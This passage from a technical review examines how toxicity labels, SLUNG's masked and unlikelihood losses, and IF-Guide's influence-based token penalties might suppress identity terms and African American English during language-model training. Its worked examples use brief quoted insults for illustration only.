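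Kennedy and colleagues found this problem in a BERT classifier trained on posts from Gab. "Jews", "islam", "mexican" and "muslim" were among the 20 words blamed most, much like the identity terms that SHAP found in commercial services' false positives. The classifier labelled both a racist Gab post and a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans as hateful, and both contained the word "black". It also flagged about 22% of 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mentioned groups, though the researchers assumed these articles contained no hate speech outside quotations.

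Deleting 25 group names from all the texts reduced these false positives to about 10%, but the F1 for detecting hate fell from 67.9 to 63.4. Keeping the names and penalising the classifier during training for treating them as evidence of hate worked better. At the stronger of two settings, false positives also fell to about 10%, while F1 fell to 66.7, a drop smaller than the variation between training runs. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu, 2022) also reduced bias by masking the names of targeted groups.

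*ToxiTrace* (2026), a method for Chinese text, combines attribution with a language model. It gives the language model a classifier's most influential words as cues, and the language model then marks the toxic passage. The language model could leave out a group name that the classifier had wrongly treated as toxic, but the cues could also lead it to repeat the mistake.

### Counting words

The cheapest labels come from word counts. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, made a table of token scores from RealToxicityPrompts. Leaving out a small correction for rare tokens, the score of a token $v$ is

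$$z(v) = \frac{\ln \text{odds}_{\text{toxic}}(v) - \ln \text{odds}_{\text{nontoxic}}(v)}{\sqrt{1/n_{\text{toxic}}(v) + 1/n_{\text{nontoxic}}(v)}}.$$

Here $n(v)$ is how often the token occurs in that kind of text, and its odds are $n(v)$ divided by the number of all other tokens. A positive score means that the token is more typical of toxic text. These are some of the 50 highest-scoring tokens:

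| Rank | Token | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | you | 39.69 |
| 5 | stupid | 30.47 |
| 6 | her | 29.19 |
| 26 | idiot | 16.86 |
| 33 | black | 15.40 |
| 35 | woman | 15.32 |
| 36 | she | 15.25 |
| 37 | dumb | 15.24 |
| 44 | women | 14.52 |
| 46 | man | 14.25 |

"Black" and "woman" rank above "dumb". "Gay" and "Muslim" are not in the top 50 for toxic text, and neither is any spelling distinctive of AAE. The top tokens for nontoxic text include "the", "government", "officials", "percent" and many numbers. The table therefore reflects the difference between conversation and news writing as well as the difference between toxic and civil text.

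A token has the same score in every sentence, so the table cannot flag a word in an insult without also flagging it elsewhere. In the abusive sentence, "you" scores 39.69, higher than "stupid" at 30.47, and "man" scores 14.25. In "I am a gay man", "man" again scores 14.25 and "I" scores 20.58. "Gay" scores below 14.09, the lowest score in the top 50, in both sentences.

Which identity terms get blamed also depends on where the toxic text comes from. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied, "gay" was about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in the rest, while "black" was only 1.2 times as common. A table built from those comments would probably link "gay" to toxicity much more strongly than "black".

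An and colleagues use the scores to steer a model during generation by boosting tokens typical of the target text. At each step, the software takes the 100 likeliest tokens, picks the half with the highest scores for the target, and makes each of those 4.5 times as likely relative to the others. When the target was nontoxic text, almost none of the boosted tokens had a toxic score. "Black" would therefore almost never get the boost, and would become less likely relative to the words that did. The researchers did not test how this affected text about groups.

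The Toxic Spans competition tried all three kinds of label on the same 2,000 comments:

| How the system chose toxic words | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best system trained on human highlights | 70.83 |
| Word list taken from human highlights | 64.98 |
| Best attribution method (SHAP with BERT) | 59.87 |
| Word list from counts in whole comments | 41.55 |
| Random guessing | 12.22 |

A simple word list scored within six F1 points of the best system because most of the highlights were common insults. Because F1 measures agreement with the annotators, a system gains points by flagging a group name whenever they did, so a high score is not evidence that a method spares identity terms.

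### Why dialect is harder

If a method wrongly blames identity terms, a developer can list them and exempt them, as Kennedy and colleagues did with 25 names. A developer can't do the same for dialect. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) describes features that annotators can use to recognise AAE, including habitual "be", "been" for the distant past, "done" for completed events, verbs without a final "-s", and the omission of "is" or "are". "Be", "been" and "done" are ordinary English words, and the last two features are omissions, which leave no token to exempt.

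If a classifier is biased against AAE grammar, the word "be" might raise its toxicity score for "She be telling people she eight." The missing "is" might also raise the score, but attribution can only assign that effect to words that are present, such as "she" or "eight". Exempting these three words would fix this sentence but leave "He eat" or "They been left" unprotected. Exempting every word that can play a part in AAE grammar would cover much of the language, including words that occur in real insults.

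Word counts might do less harm here. The table has one score for "be", which mostly reflects its standard uses, so habitual "be" would probably not be blamed. "She" has a high toxic score, but its score is the same in the standard version of the sentence.

AAE spellings such as "Imma" are more exposed, and their absence from the top 50 is weak evidence that they are safe, because the score depends on how common a token is. Given equal amounts of toxic and nontoxic text, a word that occurs 3,000 times in the toxic text and 1,000 times in the nontoxic text scores about 30, like "stupid". A word that occurs 30 times and 10 times is also three times as frequent in the toxic text, but it scores about 3. A rare spelling could therefore be as strongly associated with toxicity as a common insult and still rank far below it.

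Some of the bias against AAE comes from individual words, mainly swear words. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated part of *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) and broadly confirmed that swear words affect how hate speech classifiers treat AAE, though the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the words. A developer could exempt swear words from a toxicity penalty, but they are among the words it is meant to target.

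In their relabelling study, Zhou and colleagues also found that toxicity labels in 86,000 tweets had a correlation of 0.67 with swear words and only 0.04 with neutral identity terms. A classifier trained on these tweets flagged 65% of the harmless tweets with swear words and 10% of those with neutral identity terms. The team then tried several ways to make classifiers rely less on such cues. Some reduced errors on particular kinds of words, but the classifiers still flagged AAE disproportionately.

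Swear words don't fully explain the bias against AAE either. Sap and colleagues found that most of the correlations between AAE and toxicity labels remained when they removed any single word. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six scoring methods on written and spoken English, controlling for grammar, vocabulary and meaning, and found that most were still biased against AAE expressions.

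Human highlighting could avoid these problems if the annotators understood AAE. An annotator who misreads a harmless AAE post as offensive has to highlight something to justify the label, and may pick an ordinary word or the whole sentence. Neither HateXplain nor the Toxic Spans task reported results by dialect, so nobody knows how often this happened.

### Hate without a toxic word

Token labels can also miss toxicity, especially implicit hate, which uses no slurs. Hartmann and colleagues cite a ToxiGen sentence claiming that people's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. It names no group, and each word is harmless on its own.

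Annotators can highlight all of such a sentence or none of it, and the datasets handle this in opposite ways. In the Toxic Spans task, annotators who thought a whole comment was toxic ticked a box and highlighted nothing. This is one reason why some toxic comments have no words labelled toxic (6.1% of the training comments and 19.7% of the test comments). Another is probably that annotators disagreed. The official labels mark no toxic words in "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove", perhaps because the annotators chose different parts of it. In the data from Atil and colleagues, the highlight covered the entire sentence in 33% of cases.

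Under the first convention, a penalty would skip the melanin sentence, and the model would learn it like any other text. Under the second, the penalty would apply to every word, including "the" and "person". Attribution might spread a little blame over many words, or find none if the classifier missed the hate, as commercial services often do. Word counts would probably miss it too, since "melanin" is rare and the other words are common everywhere. To penalise this kind of hate without penalising harmless words elsewhere, a developer has to judge at least the whole sentence.

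## Ignoring or penalising flagged tokens: the SLUNG experiments

A developer can judge toxicity sentence by sentence and still choose how the model learns from each token. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG). Models that never see toxic text are worse at recognising it, but ordinary training on such text teaches them to write it. SLUNG therefore keeps the flagged text in the training documents for the model to read, but does not reward the model for predicting it.

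When a forum thread contains an insult followed by a calm reply, SLUNG trains the model to predict the reply but not the insult. Predicting the reply is easier if the model has learned something about what the insult means.

### What the two losses do to a token

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to token $i$ of a document, and let $l_i$ be 1 if the token is flagged and 0 if it is not. SLUNG minimises

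$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \big[(1-l_i)\,\ln p_i + l_i\, f_i\big].$$

Unflagged tokens get the ordinary loss. For flagged tokens, Wang and colleagues tried a masked loss, with $f_i = 0$, and an unlikelihood loss, with $f_i = \ln(1-p_i)$.

The two differ in their gradient on the token's own logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises with the logit, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. A token's probability $p$ rises with its logit at the rate $p(1-p)$, so the gradient of $-\ln(1-p)$ is $p(1-p)/(1-p) = p$.

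| Loss on the token | Gradient on its logit | At $p = 0.9$ | At $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $-\ln p$ | $p - 1$ | -0.10 | -0.99 |
| Masked, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlikelihood, $-\ln(1-p)$ | $p$ | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Unlikelihood pushes a token's probability down hardest when the model assigns it a high probability, and the push weakens as that probability falls. Reversing the sign of the ordinary loss would instead push harder as the probability fell, because the ordinary loss has its strongest effect on tokens to which the model assigns a low probability.

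This is awkward when the labels cover whole sentences, because the most predictable words in an insult are often harmless. In "Shut up, you stupid gay man", a model might give "up" a probability of 0.6 after "Shut", and "gay" a probability of 0.01 (invented numbers). The downward push on "up" would then be 60 times as strong as the push on "gay". The model can easily relearn "up" because the word occurs in so much unflagged text, but it has fewer chances to relearn a rarer word.

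Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop models from repeating themselves. They penalised words already in the text but also rewarded the correct next word at every position. SLUNG penalises the actual next word and rewards nothing at that position. The lost probability goes to all the other tokens, in proportion to their existing probabilities. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticised the original method for unintentionally making irrelevant tokens more likely, and SLUNG's version has even less to prevent this.

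### Training on toxic Reddit text

Wang and colleagues used OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters whose developers had filtered its training data for toxicity. They took a late checkpoint and repeated the last 1,020 steps of training, about 4 billion tokens, replacing some of the original documents with toxic ones from Reddit. The Reddit documents made up about 212 million tokens, or 5% of the total. They ran each method three times, each with different Reddit documents and a different order of training data.

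The penalty acts on single tokens, but the labels came from a sentence classifier, and every token took the score of its sentence. If the classifier flagged "Shut up, you stupid gay man", SLUNG treated "gay" and "man" the same as "stupid". If the classifier wrongly flagged "I am a gay man", SLUNG treated all five words as toxic.

The two losses also used very different thresholds. The masked version covered the 115 million tokens in sentences scoring above 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The unlikelihood version penalised only the 34 million tokens in sentences scoring above 0.99, and trained normally on the 81 million between the two thresholds. Wang and colleagues chose the higher threshold because penalising those 81 million tokens had slightly worsened the model. They explain that unlikelihood is more sensitive to false positives, since penalising a lot of normal text distorts what the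 model generates.

Much of the text that the masked version ignored was probably harmless, because a threshold of 0.0001 catches so much. The classifier comes from Dolma, the collection of text on which OLMo was trained. *Dolma* (2024) reports that even a threshold of 0.0004 would have removed 29% to 35% of the content from ordinary web pages.

Dolma's developers trained the classifier on comments labelled by Jigsaw. To check for dialect bias, they compared Reddit forums for different countries and found that the share of comments marked as toxic differed by less than five percentage points between any two. Comparing countries cannot reveal a bias against AAE within the United States.

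In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters, including Dolma's toxicity classifier, on 235,490 web documents that a statistical model had identified as probable AAE and the same number of white-aligned ones. Thirteen filters, including the toxicity classifier, were more likely to remove the AAE documents. But the statistical model is unreliable on web text. When AAE speakers checked documents from C4 that it had rated at least 80% likely to be AAE, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rap artists' names. The result is therefore better evidence of bias against words associated with Black culture than of bias against AAE grammar, as in "She be telling people she eight."

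*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses finer labels for masking. It gives each token its own risk score and masks the highest-scoring share of tokens across the whole dataset, so harmless tokens near a risky one can still contribute to training.

### Toxicity, recognition and harmless Reddit text

SLUNG worked as intended. On 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the model trained in the ordinary way on all the Reddit text wrote by far the most toxic continuations, as scored by Perspective. Both SLUNG versions wrote much less toxic text and were also better than that model at recognising toxicity. Wang and colleagues tested recognition by training a simple classifier on each model's internal numbers to separate toxic from harmless comments. The advantage remained after the team trained the models to follow instructions.

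Recognising toxicity is a narrow kind of understanding. The test used comments from Civil Comments. A model could score well partly by associating "gay" with abuse, and the test doesn't measure how well it handles harmless text that mentions gay men.

The closest evidence on collateral suppression is the models' perplexity on non-toxic Reddit documents unseen in training. The table shows how each model treated the three groups of Reddit tokens.

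| Model | Score below 0.0001 (97M tokens) | 0.0001 to 0.99 (81M) | Above 0.99 (34M) | Perplexity on nontoxic Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Absent | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
| Low-risk baseline | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Masked | Masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Unlikelihood | 17.91 |

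Masking did no measurable damage, since its perplexity of 17.14 is indistinguishable from the low-risk baseline's 17.19 given the reported uncertainties of 0.03 and 0.07. Training on harmless Reddit sentences lowered perplexity from 18.78 to 17.19, but unlikelihood did some damage, and the model trained with it achieved only a little over half of that improvement.

The most informative comparison is between the unlikelihood model and the toxic baseline, because they differ only in the loss on the 34 million highest-scoring tokens. Changing the loss on these tokens, which are less than 1% of the training data, raised perplexity on harmless text from 17.41 in the toxic baseline to 17.91 in the unlikelihood model. The increase is unlikely to come from missing ordinary training on those tokens, since the low-risk baseline never trained on them and had lower perplexity than both models.

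Wang and colleagues suggest that unlikelihood moved the model away from text that resembles Reddit, even when it is harmless. This is plausible because, once a flagged sentence has begun, the loss penalises every word the writer used without specifying what should replace it. The model can reduce the loss by becoming worse at predicting informal comments in general. On Dolma text, where such comments are less common, all the trained models had nearly the same perplexity (10.82 or 10.83).

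None of these results were broken down by dialect or identity group, so they don't show whether performance fell more on AAE or text about gay men than on average. Averages can hide large effects on rare words. If a word makes up one token in 1,000 and becomes 20 times less likely, the average loss rises by only 0.003. That would raise perplexity from 17.14 to 17.19, a difference too small to detect here.

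A dialect comparison would have needed no new data, because the perplexity tests that Dolma's developers used already included balanced sets of AAE and white-aligned tweets.

### Authors the model knew but did not name

Wang and colleagues also tested SLUNG on a task unrelated to toxicity, learning facts about people without learning to write their names. The task was a stand-in for learning from copyrighted text without reproducing it. They used TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about invented authors, so OLMo could not have known the facts beforehand.

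The team trained the models only on the answers. Here the labels were exact and flagged only the tokens in the authors' names. The team then asked the models the questions, counted how often a response contained any author's first or last name, and had GPT-4o judge whether the responses were correct.

| Model | Responses with a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
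| Direct training | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

Both SLUNG models learned many of the facts, though fewer than the directly trained model. They almost never used the names, mostly replacing them with pronouns or leaving them out. When asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, the directly trained model began its answer with her full name, while the masked model began, "She is best known for writing books in the genre of Chick Lit."

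The masked model's behaviour is more surprising because its loss never penalised names. The original OLMo often copied names from the questions, and masking reduced the rate from 57.5% to 4.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to produce a word is enough to discourage it.

The ordinary loss on other words helps to explain why. When the correct next word is "She", that loss lowers the logit of every alternative, with a gradient equal to the alternative's current probability. A name with probability $p$ therefore gets the same downward push on its logit as it would from an unlikelihood loss. Masking removes the upward push where the name occurs, while the loss on other words continues to lower the name's logit.

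Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 answers begin with a name, 10 with a pronoun and 30 with some other word. With ordinary training, an ideal model would begin with a pronoun 10% of the time. With the names masked, it learns only from the other 40 answers, so it would begin with a pronoun 25% of the time and never with a name.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a related use of masking, in which models read an invented word throughout their training text but were not trained to produce it. After further training on risky advice, these models behaved more safely than otherwise identical models trained without the mask, though the researchers could not explain why.

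### From names to identity terms

The same arithmetic applies to an identity term, except that the term also occurs in unflagged sentences. Take all the places in the training data where a given context occurs. In a share $u$ of them the next word is the identity term in an unflagged sentence, and in a share $f$ it is the term in a flagged one. The remaining places have other words, none of them flagged. With enough training, an ideal model would give the term these probabilities:

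- ordinary loss: $u + f$
- masked loss: $u/(1-f)$
- unlikelihood loss: $u$

For masking, this is the value of $p$ that minimises $-u\ln p-(1-u-f)\ln(1-p)$. Unlikelihood adds $-f\ln(1-p)$, which moves the minimum to $u$.

Suppose that "gay" follows "I am a" in 10 of 1,000 places, and that the classifier flags six of those sentences, three of them by mistake. With correct labels, the masked model would give "gay" a probability of 7/997, or 0.70%. With the mistaken labels, it would give 0.40%, and the unlikelihood model would give almost exactly the same. Masking is gentler than unlikelihood inside sentences where nearly everything is flagged, but it doesn't protect a word when the classifier's mistakes remove its harmless uses from training.

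The name experiment also suggests that the resulting model might understand a question about a gay couple and answer it correctly, but refer to them only as "the couple". The answer would be fluent, pass a toxicity classifier and get full marks on a test of factual knowledge. In AAE, the model could easily substitute a standard form. After "She", "be" is usually a sign of dialect, so if the classifier flags many AAE sentences, the ordinary loss on "She is" could gradually teach the model to write that instead of "She be".

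These predictions rest on an analogy that is weak in several ways. The authors' names were flagged every time they occurred, so $u$ was zero, while most identity terms also appear in a lot of unflagged text. The names were new to OLMo, which had learned words like "gay" and "be" from trillions of tokens before the toxicity experiment began. The name models also made three passes through a small dataset with nothing else in it, whereas flagged Reddit text was under 3% of the data in the toxicity experiment. These differences should all make identity terms harder to suppress than the names were.

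Pronouns are also unusually good substitutes for names. "She" can replace "Roshni Rahman" with little loss of meaning, but removing "gay" from "I am a gay man" loses the point of the sentence. A model might keep the identity term because nothing else fits, or it might drop the term anyway, and the name experiment cannot show which.

Masking the loss on a word also doesn't change what a model learns from reading that word as context. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) tested this by corrupting the training text of small language models with predictable replacement words. Masking the loss on the replacements undid none of the damage, because the models still read them when predicting later words. Marking the replacements as unreliable in the input undid about 40% of it. SLUNG is designed to have the model read flagged words. But if "gay" often appears in flagged insults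 followed by hostile replies that the classifier misses, the model is still trained to predict hostility after the word.

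## Pushing down tokens traced to toxic output: IF-Guide

SLUNG relies on a classifier to find toxic sentences in the training data. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a technique called influence functions to estimate which tokens in the data lead a model to write toxic text, whether or not they look toxic. It then trains the model to make those tokens less likely.

### Influence functions

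The direct way to learn what a training text contributed is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing that for millions of texts is impractical, so an influence function estimates each text's effect from gradients. One gradient gives the direction in which training on the text slightly shifts the model's parameters, and another gives the direction that would make a particular output more likely. If the two directions are similar, the text probably encouraged that output. *Explaining undesirable model behavior* describes using the technique to check whether a model's revisionist answers come from sources such as state propaganda.

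Coalson and colleagues first tried the standard version on Pythia-160M, a small open model that they trained on one billion tokens of web text. They removed the documents with the most influence on toxic output and retrained the model. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. The method worked poorly partly because influential documents often contained many ordinary tokens, such as punctuation and "the", which help a model write any kind of text.

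IF-Guide therefore compares toxic text with nontoxic text. The team took prompts and their completions from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the completions with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier from the company Unitary. About 20,000 completions scored above 0.75 and became the toxic reference set. About 64,000 scored below 0.25 and became the nontoxic one. Each token in the training data then gets the score

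$$S = (\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})\cdot d,$$

where $d$ is the estimated shift in the model's parameters from training on that token, and $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients of the log-probability of the toxic and nontoxic completions. A positive score means that learning to predict the token helps toxic completions more than nontoxic ones.

In an invented model with two parameters, let $\bar g_{\text{tox}} = (3, 1)$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}} = (1, 2)$. Learning "stupid" shifts the parameters by (0.2, -0.1), which raises the log-probability of toxic completions by 0.5 and leaves that of nontoxic ones unchanged, so the score is 0.5. Learning a comma shifts them by (0.1, 0.1), which raises the log-probability of toxic completions by 0.4 and of nontoxic ones by 0.3, so the score is 0.1. Without subtracting the nontoxic effect, the comma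 would score 0.4, almost as high as the insult.

### From scores to penalised tokens

Coalson and colleagues found that simply penalising the highest-scoring tokens did not work well. IF-Guide selects them in four steps:

1. It flags every token whose score is above the 99th percentile for the whole training set.
2. It ranks the documents by how many flagged tokens they contain and by the sum of those tokens' scores, combining the two with a harmonic mean. A document with one stray flagged token ranks low.
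3. Starting with the top document, it selects each flagged token and one neighbouring token on each side.
4. It stops when it has selected 2% of all tokens, or 20 million out of one billion.

These settings imply that at least half of the tokens IF-Guide penalises are neighbours. Only 1% of tokens, or 10 million, can score above the 99th percentile, so at least 10 million of the 20 million selected tokens did not. IF-Guide selected those tokens only because they were near high-scoring ones, and would do so even if their own scores suggested that learning them makes a model less toxic.

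The document ranking also spares at most a third of the flagged tokens in the training set. Each flagged token brings at most two neighbours with it, so filling the quota of 20 million tokens takes at least 6.7 million flagged tokens, two thirds of the total.

In "Shut up, you stupid gay man", suppose only "stupid" is above the threshold. If the document ranks high enough, IF-Guide penalises "you", "stupid" and "gay".

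### Reversing the ordinary loss

For the selected tokens, IF-Guide reverses the sign of the ordinary loss. If $T$ is the set of selected positions and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j\notin T}\ln p_j \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j\in T}\ln p_j.$$

Coalson and colleagues set the strength $\lambda$ to 1. The gradient of $\ln p$ with respect to the token's own logit is $1-p$, whereas the gradient of the unlikelihood loss in SLUNG is $p$.

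| Probability of the token | Downward push, unlikelihood ($p$) | Downward push, IF-Guide ($1-p$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

IF-Guide and unlikelihood push a token down equally hard when its probability is 0.5, but IF-Guide pushes 99 times as hard when the probability is 0.01. In the abusive test sentence, unlikelihood pushed "up" (probability 0.6) down much harder than "gay" (0.01). If IF-Guide had selected both tokens, it would have pushed "gay" down about two and a half times as hard as "up".

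IF-Guide's loss also keeps pushing a word's probability down, however low it already is. Halving a probability of 0.001 lowers the unlikelihood loss by only 0.0005, but it lowers IF-Guide's loss by 0.69, the same as any other halving. Identity terms and dialect forms are unlikely in most contexts, because many other words could come next, so flagging them by mistake suppresses them much more under IF-Guide's loss than under the unlikelihood loss.

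Ordinary uses of a word work against the penalty. Each unselected use pulls the word's logit up with a strength of $1-p$, which is exactly the strength with which a selected use pushes it down, so in any given context they cancel one for one. Suppose that a word follows some context in an unselected use a share $u$ of the time and in a selected use a share $f$ of the time, and that none of the other words there are selected. With enough training, an ideal model would give the word a probability of

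$$\frac{u-f}{1-2f}\quad\text{if } u>f,\qquad\text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose again that "gay" follows "I am a" in 10 of 1,000 places. If IF-Guide selects three of those uses, all in abusive text, the ideal probability of "gay" is 0.40%, compared with 0.70% under either SLUNG loss. If it also selects three harmless uses by mistake, the six selected uses outnumber the other four and the ideal probability is zero, compared with about 0.40% under either SLUNG loss.

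Real training stops long before this ideal, and a neural network does not learn each context separately. With only 2% of tokens selected, ordinary uses also outnumber penalised ones by 49 to 1 on average, so most words are safe in most contexts. A word is at risk in contexts where it is rare and much of its use is abusive or looks abusive. Too strong a penalty can also damage the whole model. When Coalson and colleagues raised $\lambda$ above 1, so that a selected use outweighed an ordinary one, training became unstable, models tended to repeat tokens endlessly, and toxicity scores rose above 0.80.

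### Toxicity and fluency

The main experiments trained four models from scratch, each with four passes over the same billion tokens. The table gives the results for Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters. The toxicity measures are the usual two from RealToxicityPrompts, but the scores come from Detoxify, so they are not comparable with Perspective's.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity on web text | LAMBADA accuracy |
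|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.585 | 0.591 | 18.74 | 0.509 |
| Word filtering | 0.458 | 0.448 | 18.48 | 0.498 |
| Toxicity filtering | 0.375 | 0.357 | 18.58 | 0.491 |
| DPO | 0.437 | 0.433 | 19.14 | 0.544 |
| RAD | 0.162 | 0.138 | not reported | 0.522 |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 0.065 | 22.22 | 0.464 |

The two filters replace training documents that contain banned words or score above 0.25 on Detoxify. DPO trains a finished model on pairs of preferred and rejected completions, and RAD uses a reward model to steer generation. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a story passage from its wider context.

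IF-Guide produced the least toxic text but also the worst predictions. Perplexity rose from 18.74 to 22.22, an increase in loss of 0.17 per token, which is about what the strictest document filter of Welbl and colleagues added on clean text. Perplexity rose less for Pythia-160M (4%) and more for Llama-3.2-1B (29%). Coalson and colleagues think larger models were affected more because they had too little training data, and expect the increase to shrink with realistic amounts. They did not have the computing budget to test this or to repeat any training run, so the figures have no error bars.

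IF-Guide reduced toxicity ninefold according to Detoxify, but only 2.4-fold according to a classifier built to detect implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes. That classifier put the probability of toxicity at 0.563 before IF-Guide and 0.230 after. Implicit toxicity may be harder to remove. But Detoxify also labelled the reference sets, so part of the ninefold reduction may come from the model learning to avoid what Detoxify in particular scores as toxic.

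Fluency fell much less when the team applied IF-Guide to models that had already finished ordinary training. Further training on up to 800 million tokens cut expected maximum toxicity by a factor of 3.0 to 5.7 in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Perplexity rose by at most 6.5%, and LAMBADA accuracy fell by at most 1.4%. Fluency probably held up better because this training used a fifth of the tokens and a tenth of the learning rate. The models had also already learned the ordinary uses of each word. That should help identity terms too, though the averages don't show whether it did.

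### How much the choice of tokens matters

A further set of experiments, on Pythia-410M, separates the choice of tokens from the penalty on them.

| Training method | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.575 | 20.80 | 0.476 |
| Toxicity filtering | 0.334 | 20.60 | 0.464 |
| IF-Guide's tokens, ignored ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.263 | 20.78 | 0.482 |
| IF-Guide's tokens, penalised ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.085 | 21.88 | 0.462 |
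| Whole sequences flagged by Detoxify, penalised | 0.211 | 88.43 | 0.169 |

In IF-Guide, masking the loss on the selected tokens more than halved the probability of toxicity without measurably raising perplexity. SLUNG's masked version was similarly harmless on average. Penalising the tokens in IF-Guide reduced toxicity much further but raised perplexity by about 5%.

The last row is the study's clearest evidence for narrow penalties. When the team applied the reversed loss to whole sequences that Detoxify had flagged, perplexity quadrupled and LAMBADA accuracy fell by almost two thirds. Coalson and colleagues explain that the classifier selected too many harmless tokens. A loss this aggressive needs precise targets, and choosing single tokens avoided most of this damage.

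However, the narrowest version, which penalised only the flagged tokens and not their neighbours, hardly worked. Its probability of toxicity was 0.43, worse than plain toxicity filtering. Adding one neighbour on each side lowered this to 0.09, but adding two gave 0.45. The number of penalised tokens cannot explain why one neighbour helped so much, because a run that included neighbours but penalised only 5 million tokens in total still reached 0.28, while the version without them could penalise up to 10 million. The team suggests that two neighbours bring in too much harmless context. Such a large swing between adjacent settings, each run only once, is also a reason to doubt the exact values. If the pattern is real, much of IF-Guide's success comes from penalising tokens that its own scores did not flag.

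### How harmless words could be caught

Coalson and colleagues did not measure effects on dialects or on harmless text about particular groups, so what follows is inference from how the method works.

The reference labels are an obvious source of error. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* warns that Detoxify is likely to flag any comment with a swear word or an insult, whatever its tone. "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70%, but 0.05% without "stupid". The model card for one version, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, adds that this tendency could create bias against vulnerable minority groups. IF-Guide probably used that version, since its paper reports the same toxicity categories. That model's training included a step to reduce bias against identity terms, so it should be less likely than early classifiers to mislabel "I am a gay man" as toxic. But the card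 mentions no such step for dialects or reclaimed slurs.

IF-Guide averages over thousands of reference completions, so scattered classification mistakes largely cancel out, but consistent ones remain. If Detoxify regularly scores friendly AAE sentences containing a swear word above 0.75, the toxic gradient will partly point towards AAE, and training tokens that teach AAE will score higher. The gap between the two thresholds removes completions with intermediate scores, but not mistakes with extreme scores, such as the 99.70% given to a sentence about an essay.

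Identity terms could score highly even if every label were right. Word counts by An and colleagues linked "black" and "woman" to toxic text in RealToxicityPrompts, which supplied IF-Guide's references. A harmless sentence that makes a model more likely to write "black" also makes it slightly more likely to write the abusive completions that contain the word. The nontoxic references fully offset this only if they use the word as often. The counts also linked conversational words to toxicity, so informal writing in general may score higher than it should.

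Tokens with low predicted probability are also more likely to pass the threshold, because they produce large gradients and can get large scores in either direction. A token predicted with confidence produces almost no gradient, so its score is close to zero. In "She be telling people she eight", a model trained mostly on standard English would probably rate "be" and "eight" as unlikely, since this is where the dialect differs. If the references are biased against informal speech, these tokens are the most likely to be flagged, and the loss then lowers their probability at nearly full strength.

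The document ranking protects some harmless text. A single harmless mention of a gay man in an article about architecture would probably not be penalised, because the article would have few other flagged tokens. An essay by a gay writer about years of abuse, with the insults quoted, would rank much higher, and IF-Guide would then penalise every flagged token in it, including those in the writer's own sentences. Coalson and colleagues illustrate the penalty in their conference slides with a sentence that also reports abuse, namely the slurs a man used against women "according to official documents".

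That sentence is the closest thing to a published example of what IF-Guide selects. The paper's appendices print text that the models generated, but none of the 20 million selected training tokens. The code is public, so others could list the words that IF-Guide selects most often and check whether "gay", "black" or "Imma" is among them. They would need a separate list for each scoring model, though. When Coalson and colleagues compared the tokens selected with four different models, any two lists shared 45% on average. Only 2% would be expected by chance, but more than half of the penalised tokens still depend on which model did the scoring. Coalson and colleagues also acknowledge that irrelevant documents, such as ones dominated by a repeated token, sometimes get high scores.

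### Suppressed or forgotten

Coalson and colleagues examined the penalty's effect inside the models with the logit lens, which converts a model's internal numbers at each layer into the token it would predict if it stopped there. On 426 prompts where untreated Pythia-1B would continue with a toxic word, the average probability of that word rose to 0.16 in the late layers. In the IF-Guide model, it stayed at or below 0.004 in every layer. They conclude that IF-Guide avoids toxic concepts entirely.

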